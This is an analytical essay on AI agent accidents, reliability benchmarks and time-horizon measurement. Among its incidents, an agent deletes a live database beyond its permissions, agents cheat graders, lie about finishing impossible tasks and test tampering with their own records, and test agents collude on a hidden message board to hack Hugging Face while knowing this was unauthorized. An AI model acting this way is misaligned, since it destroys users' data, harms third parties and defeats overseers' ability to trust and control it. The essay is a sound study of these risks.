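In the best-documented recent accident, on 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the founder's account that customers lost reservations and new signups, and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

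The agent could do this much damage only because other people had also made mistakes. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it itself. It found an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway required no confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent remaining restore point was months old.

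On balance this case looks like a reckless accident, but it is closer to the boundary with deliberate misbehavior than the headlines suggest. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not checked. If so, it did not delete the live data on purpose. However, the agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user had not explicitly requested, and admitted that nobody had asked it to delete anything. An agent that knowingly broke this rule would have misbehaved deliberately, even if it never meant to touch the live data. But the rule as quoted concerned commands for a version-control program, and Business Today also says that the agent had misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". A model's later explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted.

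A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only some of the data. A more capable model can therefore still confuse two databases, though two cases are too few to show whether such accidents are becoming more or less common.

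Lists of incidents don't provide a rate either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without damage over the same period. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against this kind of incident.

### What reliability tests measure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton paper, contains some of the most systematic measurements of reliability from 2026. It tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Its twelve metrics measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. These four criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Over the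 two years, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

The metrics exclude success rates by design, so they don't show that agents still fail about as often as they used to. For each task, consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. An agent scores 0 on a task it solves half the time, 0.64 on one it solves nine times in ten, and a perfect 1 on one it never solves. A model can therefore solve many more tasks than its predecessor without becoming more consistent.

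This also explains how the Princeton results can be true alongside METR's, which seem more encouraging. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so the length of tasks agents could do dependably grew about as fast as the length they could do half the time. Both results can hold if agents improve mostly by turning tasks they usually fail into tasks they usually complete. Some tasks would still have unpredictable outcomes, but those tasks would be longer than before.

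To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent violates a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, by the average severity of its violations. They keep the result out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average. This is close to what is needed to forecast harm from accidents. But the severity scale has only three levels, and the harm a violation does depends on what the agent has access to. For example, the same deletion would have done PocketOS very little harm if its backups had been stored somewhere else.

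### Fewer errors and more harm

Total accident harm depends on the number of tasks agents do and the expected harm per task. Suppose that in one year the accident rate per task halves, companies give agents four times as many tasks, and broader permissions double the average loss per accident. Total accident harm would quadruple. To keep it constant, the accident rate would have to fall to an eighth of its original level.

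Longer assignments can also cancel out gains in reliability. Under Ord's formula, if an agent's horizon doubles and people give it tasks twice as long, it fails just as often as before. People have good reason to assign longer tasks, because those tasks are worth more. And if a string of successes leads people to check less of the work, they will catch fewer of the remaining errors in time.

The crossing point moves when a change affects accidents and deliberate misbehavior unequally. Separate backups, for example, protect a company well against an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake, but less well against one that is trying to destroy data and can look for the backups first. More total harm from accidents doesn't by itself mean that the crossing point is further away, because wider use creates more opportunities for both accidents and deliberate misbehavior, and broad permissions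 make both more harmful.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

The PocketOS deletion is the kind of failure that Hägele and colleagues expect from advanced AI. Their split of a model's errors into bias and variance takes this form:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the correct answer. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

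Their coding experiment shows what this means in practice. They record whether a model's code passes each of a set of automatic tests, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a single test, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

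The share from variance equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model ran again. So an "incoherent" failure in this experiment is one that a second attempt would probably fix.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. Besides the coding tasks, they used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions designed to reveal attitudes that would be dangerous in an advanced AI. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The share of variance grew with length in every model and type of task. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently in nearly every run.

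Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

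Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Letting models reason longer reduced incoherence only slightly, and did not reduce it for Sonnet 4. The researchers doubt that averaging would work for agents acting in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. Agents could still compare several proposals before an irreversible step, which would prevent some accidents but also make harmful plans more reliable.

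Hägele and colleagues predict that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal will be less common than accidents, but their prediction covers only goals that nobody trained into the AI. They also say that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important. An agent that cheats because training rewarded cheating is misbehaving deliberately, so even on their view accidents would not be the only problem.

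#### What the critics dispute

Most of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". In the table above, the model that passes nine runs in ten scores three times as high on incoherence as the one that passes three, although it fails a seventh as often. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A skilled poker player who bluffs at random would count as incoherent when the bluffs fail. A very capable model could therefore have a tiny error, almost all of it from variance, and its high incoherence score would be no reason to think it harmless.

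The researchers accepted part of this and revised their blog post to clarify that they measure what errors consist of, not how many there are or how consistent a model is when it succeeds. One of them still defended the conclusion, arguing that if a model's bias is far smaller than its variance, any wrong goal it pursues will probably differ between copies and from day to day. That inconsistency would hinder operations that need many copies to cooperate for months. It would do less to prevent a single destructive act, which has to succeed only once.

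Critics also accused the paper of selectively presenting its results on model size, because larger models were at least as coherent as small ones in most experiments. The reply was that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, since incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. The revised post calls the relationship inconsistent, which seems right. Another objection is that the small models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they were incompetent, so the experiment is little evidence about competent models that have different goals.

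The finding about length is more robust, but critics doubt what it shows. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the variance. Hägele and colleagues anticipated this objection. They split each question's runs at the median length and found that the longer runs were more incoherent, though about as accurate. One critic replied that some questions may allow more plausible wrong answers after a long argument than after a short one, in which case the result would reflect the questions rather than the models. The critic doesn't dispute the correlation.

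Another critic called the result trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are random. This objection fails for the coding tasks, where the share of error from variance equals the pass rate. A test that becomes harder for a model to pass should therefore show less incoherence, all else being equal, so it is not trivial that longer tasks showed more.

Researchers also disagree about what training will do. The paper argues that language models are not naturally optimizers, since almost no possible system of this kind pursues a fixed goal. Critics answered that almost none of them write grammatical English either, and developers trained models to do that. The researcher who replied agreed that every useful property takes work, but he thought developers were working hard to reduce errors in general, not to change the proportion of bias and variance in the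 errors that remain.

If most failures do turn out to be random, an agent whose harmful attempt fails may succeed by retrying, so it has more to gain from persistence than an agent that fails the same way every time. Random failures still protect people under close oversight, because the first one may well end the agent's attempts, but under weak oversight they only delay the agent.

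## What the task time horizon measures and where it stands

A time horizon summarizes an agent's results on tasks of many lengths in one number. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose this measure because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. METR's chart of time horizons has become very influential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, and that it helped people who wanted to slow AI development make their case.

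### How METR measures it

METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled people on it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of tasks have no valid timings, and for these METR uses an expert's estimate.

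These lengths could be too short or too long. According to a review of METR's original paper on the blog emptysqua.re, METR counted people who ran out of time after eight hours as having failed, so their slow attempts never entered the average. This would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are. METR thinks its lengths are probably too long, because its contractors know much less about a task than someone who does similar work every day.

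METR then gives the same tasks to an agent. It sets up the model with tools, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and launches six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and change scores where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time, as researchers do for silent-reasoning horizons. On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles.

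In this invented example, an agent makes 20 runs at each of five task lengths:

| Human time | Successes in 20 runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 19 | 95% |
| 8 minutes | 16 | 81% |
| 32 minutes | 10 | 50% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 4 | 19% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 1 | 5% |

The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at 32 minutes and 80% at about 8 minutes, so these are the agent's 50% and 80% horizons. METR's real fits also give less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family doesn't dominate the result.

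### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person new to the project, such as a freelancer, would need for the work. An experienced employee might need much less time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about 50% of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its original set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even if we knew how long a harmful plan would take a person, we couldn't tell from an agent's horizon whether the agent could carry out the plan every time or never.

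METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily divide among themselves. By its rules, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching an enormous text for a few important passages is likewise a short task done many times. Some harmful work could also be divided this way. For example, many copies of an agent could search a company's software for security flaws, and each would need only a short horizon.

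The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its headline figures come mostly from software tasks, so they are poor evidence of how long an agent could conceal something or manipulate people.

### From four minutes to a working week

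These are some of METR's 50% horizons. Most of them appear in Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

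The value for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound because the model reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. When METR added the model in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons and don't always rise with them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', so it had improved on long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours.

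The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, after adding more tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By autumn, press accounts usually gave it as four months.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, they added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended tasks that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a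 person about a working week.

These two figures fit the earlier series. Going from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 would take one doubling about every three and a half months. At the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, while at the new one of 3.6 months it grows tenfold.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success, which is hard to decide when an agent cheats. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three incompatible horizons, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

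For example, suppose that 11 of the agent's failures in the invented data were runs in which it had fooled the scoring program, six on the two-hour tasks and five on the longest. An evaluator could count these runs as failures, leave them out, or count them as successes.

| Treatment of the 11 runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures | 32 minutes |
| Left out | 37 minutes |
| Successes | About 90 minutes |

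The agent cheated in 11% of its runs, but the highest estimate is almost three times the lowest. The gap is so large because the cheating was concentrated on long tasks, where honest successes were rare.

An evaluator who counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures assumes it would have failed without cheating, although it may have been able to do the work and found the shortcut easier. An evaluator who leaves those runs out assumes the agent would have done as well as in its other runs on tasks of that length. Counting them as successes measures how well the agent can satisfy the scoring program by any means, which overstates its ability to do the work.

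Counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by only about 40%, but this difference can grow when a model cheats more often. The horizon therefore becomes less informative as agents cheat more, which is when forecasters of deliberate misbehavior would most want to rely on it.

### Too few long tasks

To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on which the agent usually fails. As agents improve, fewer of METR's tasks are hard enough. David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee notes that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

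To compute an interval like this, a researcher repeatedly draws a new collection of tasks at random from the original one, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again each time. Zhao did this 1,000 times, drawing whole families of related tasks. If the horizon depends on a handful of long tasks, it varies a lot between draws.

METR had already tried to address this problem in January 2026, when it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models significantly, but the new collection was soon too easy to measure Opus 4.6 well, too. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) said it had to build much longer tasks.

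The uncertainty matters most when estimating recent changes in the speed of progress. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours in February, its central estimate, then the horizon doubled every four months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was five hours, the doubling time was 2.3 months, and if it was 66 hours, the longest horizon has fallen. The two models' horizons were also measured on different sets of tasks. Lee therefore thought it was unclear whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

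The growth over several years is much less uncertain. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon was 75 times GPT-4's horizon.

Adding longer tasks should help, but it makes it harder to measure how long people take. Timing four people on a week-long task takes four weeks of skilled work, and any who fail contribute nothing to the estimate. METR will probably have to rely more on experts' guesses of how long tasks take.

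### Clean and forgiving tasks

Critics also object that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, few require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that real assignments often depend on other people's work and change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done the job well.

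METR accepts most of this. It found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also says even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the November update for MIT Technology Review, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

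Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people from its own network. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their credentials address doubts about their competence but don't make them representative. If they are unusually fast, METR's task lengths and time horizons are too short.

Many of these problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. If agents' horizons on messy work were always a tenth of their horizons on METR's tasks, both would double equally fast. The problems are much more serious if the gap is widening, because growth on the benchmark would then overstate growth on other work.

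The benchmark is a better guide to some harmful plans than to others. Finding a flaw in a program the agent can copy is a lot like METR's tasks, because the agent can work privately, check its own results and try again. Sabotaging a company while its staff look for the culprit is very different, because a mistake can ruin the attempt and other people react to what the agent does.

### Some tenfold increases are easier than others

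METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from three minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equal progress, using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

Their starting point was a version of METR's curve, written here in terms of the odds of success:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

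Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and α measures how capable the model is. The equation assumes that each doubling of t makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, β. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible function of log₂(t). They used the same function for every model and fitted its shape to the data, requiring that it never fall as t increased.

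The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task is therefore barely harder for AI than a three-minute one, so a slight improvement can move a model's horizon most of the way from three minutes to 25. Going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger improvement.

They checked whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise by repeatedly setting aside about a fifth of the 79 task families, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing tasks. Its predictions were better than those of METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

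The finding matters less for recent models, whose horizons are far above the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But much of the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40 came where progress was easy, and later models had to improve more for each doubling. Underlying ability could therefore have accelerated even if the doubling time stayed steady.

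Similar flat regions could exist among week-long tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian could not test this with METR's older collection. They recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever someone adds longer tasks or builds a similar benchmark. Human time may also predict difficulty poorly in other kinds of work. They cite METR's finding that human time correlated poorly with success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

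### The gap to real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' actual tasks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. It finds that benchmark-based estimates for current models are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Naam got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the agents used. He says these adjustments don't change his overall conclusions much.

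The benchmark figures in the comparison are also estimates. They work out to about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, both longer than the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview. Naam got them from a rule of thumb that relates horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point increase in the index. The multiples of 33 and 41 therefore depend on this relationship holding for newer models.

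Some of the gap arises because the two sides count different people's time. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would leave a gap of only three- or fourfold. Naam acknowledges the difference but thinks it is too small to explain the gaps.

OpenAI's November 2026 post gives success rates for tasks of two lengths, which allow a rough check. The calculation below assumes that tasks typically take 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, and draws a METR-style curve through the two points.

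| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October matches Naam's adjusted estimate. The match is partly luck, since both data points are for tasks much longer than 16 minutes and the curve may not hold at 16 minutes. But it suggests his estimate is the right order of magnitude. The implied 50% horizon is about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

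The 50% horizon also grew much faster than the 80% horizon. It more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is fairly close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would suggest, and concluded that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. That conclusion seems right for the 80% horizon, but the case for it is much weaker for the 50% horizon.

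The task lengths in OpenAI's data are estimates of how long a person would need, and nobody timed people on the same tasks. The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier post, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that post.

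Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November post, reports OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed as the models improved. If researchers started giving agents harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate progress, but if they learned which tasks suit agents, the rates would overstate it. The effect could be large, since agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train or test models.

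An agent carrying out a harmful plan inside a company would face many of the same problems that come up in the company's ordinary work, including unfamiliar code and faulty tools, so the workplace horizons are probably a better guide to such plans than METR's. If the plan has to work the first time, the 80% horizon is more relevant, and it seems to have barely moved on OpenAI's tasks. An agent that can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing needs much less reliability, so the 50% horizon, which has grown faster, is more relevant to it.

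## What incidents and risk assessments show so far

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger he called the treacherous turn. An AI system whose goals conflict with ours has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough that people can't stop it, it no longer has that reason and stops behaving well. If Bostrom is right, years without an incident would be little evidence that a system is safe, because a dangerous system waiting until it was strong enough would also behave well.

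The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought a system with bad goals would probably reveal them before it learned to hide them, which he called a sordid stumble. People would then see clumsy attempts first and have time to respond.

Which prediction comes true depends largely on whether agents learn to conceal misbehavior before or after they become able to do serious harm.

| What an agent with an unwanted goal can do | What its overseers would see |
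|---|---|
| Neither hide nor succeed | Failed attempts |
| Succeed but not hide | Successful attempts, in plain view |
| Hide but not succeed | Good behavior for now |
| Hide and succeed | Good behavior, then a successful attempt |

An agent also needs a reason to wait before misbehaving. One whose goal is a passing score before its session ends gains nothing by holding back until next year, so it will cheat today however good it is at hiding. A treacherous turn therefore requires a goal that outlasts a single task, and there is little evidence that current agents have one.

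### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to assess how far agents had come on both abilities. It mainly examined whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the company decide which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public version.

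METR worried that agents might take extra resources just to finish, or appear to finish, their current task. Agents work under limits on time and computing power, and training rewards them for appearing to finish, so they could have this motive without any longer-term ambition. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a particular older model through an account that had no credit left. Opus noted that its instructions called for that model but that the scoring program checked only the output, so it used a free model it found online instead.

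Agents cheated very often when tasks were extremely difficult or impossible. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor. 80,000 Hours points out that companies report much lower rates overall because cheating is much less common on easier tasks. Some agents also hid their cheating. One that had obtained an answer key took steps to keep its score from looking suspicious.

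Agents had opportunities to misbehave too, since they often inherit the permissions of the employee who runs them. David Rein, the METR researcher who played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, thought the company's monitoring could easily miss any single rogue action. But an agent would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant, and he estimated that Anthropic would catch the agent within days, or at most weeks.

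Agents were weakest on means. They could take roughly as much computing power as the person they worked for could access, run other agents on it, and hide this from a user who wasn't looking closely, but they were bad at almost everything they would have to do next. Some disguised suspicious commands in ways that drew more attention to them, and others gave justifications that didn't withstand scrutiny. In a separate trial, Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs, which suggests that an operation run by agents might struggle to pay for its own computing power.

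Rein also collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. This fits the other evidence of poor strategic judgment. The result rules out expert judgment, but the test is too small to rule out modest skill. A model that sorts the list once has to get at least 22 of the 32 right before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and a model that judges 60% of such strategies correctly on average would reach 22 only about one time in five.

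METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In its later summary, METR explained that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

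The companies had considerable influence over what METR could publish. Any company could leave the exercise without public disclosure until it approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public facts, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

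The finding that agents could start small rogue deployments is fairly reliable despite these limits, because a company that wanted to look good would be more likely to withhold evidence of dangerous abilities than evidence of incompetence. For the same reason, the finding that they could do no more than that depends on the companies having been open.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Within two months of METR's report, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, did far more damage than any earlier case had led people to expect. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. An agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, to prove it had succeeded. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by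 any of its models. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

On July 8 an agent with one of these impossible tasks found that it could leave messages for other agents in a service they all used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents joined this message board within days. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

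#### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within four hours, they had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they had read the paper that describes the test and inferred from it that a grader would check how they obtained each flag. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool that grader, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

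METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though METR warns that these two motives are hard to separate. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

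OpenAI's version of the test had no grader of the kind the agents feared. It checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have submitted their first cheat and received full marks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that all the agents' work did nothing for their scores.

#### Whether they had information that it was unwanted

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized in their reasoning, which METR later read, that the attack was not authorized. One wrote that the user had authorized an attack only on the assigned target, not on Hugging Face. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. The reasoning contradicts an earlier report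 in Fortune (2026), published two weeks after the attack, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task.

A few agents showed restraint. One called the attack malicious and refused to join. Another continued the intrusion but avoided using its access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent rejected this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. These exceptions show that the models could recognize a boundary and respect it, which makes the other agents' conduct harder to excuse as confusion.

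Most of the attack counts as deliberate misbehavior, because many agents wrote that they were exceeding the user's instructions. Some may have treated assignments from other agents on the board as legitimate instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, but a request from another agent doesn't cancel the user's instructions.

#### How competent they were

The agents were very good at hacking. OpenAI reports that they found and exploited previously unknown flaws, and went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

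They also organized themselves on a large scale. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger computing budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

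But the agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another sent out a confident prediction based on almost no data, and the prediction soon proved wrong. Above all, hundreds of agents worked for days to get around a check that didn't exist. METR had found the same combination of strong execution and weak judgment in the spring.

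The agents were much less skilled at hiding. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, obvious tests of doing so. In every case METR saw, the agent said it wanted to fool the automated grader. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The clearest examples were the harmless-sounding descriptions they attached to harmful changes at Hugging Face.

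The RobotCorp team cited these agents' stealth as a reason to expect inability arguments to fail. METR's findings support a narrower version of that claim, since the agents got past automated defenses but made little effort to deceive anyone who might read their reasoning. None of the agents warned a person about what the others were doing, and METR found that an agent considered doing so in only three to six of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

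#### How it came to light

Clumsy attempts give people time to respond only if someone recognizes them. By OpenAI's account, an agent in training left the first note for other agents on May 12. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the software service, and investigators then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, but agents had a new message board running the next day.

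Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the people in charge of the July response did not know that the message board existed or what it meant.

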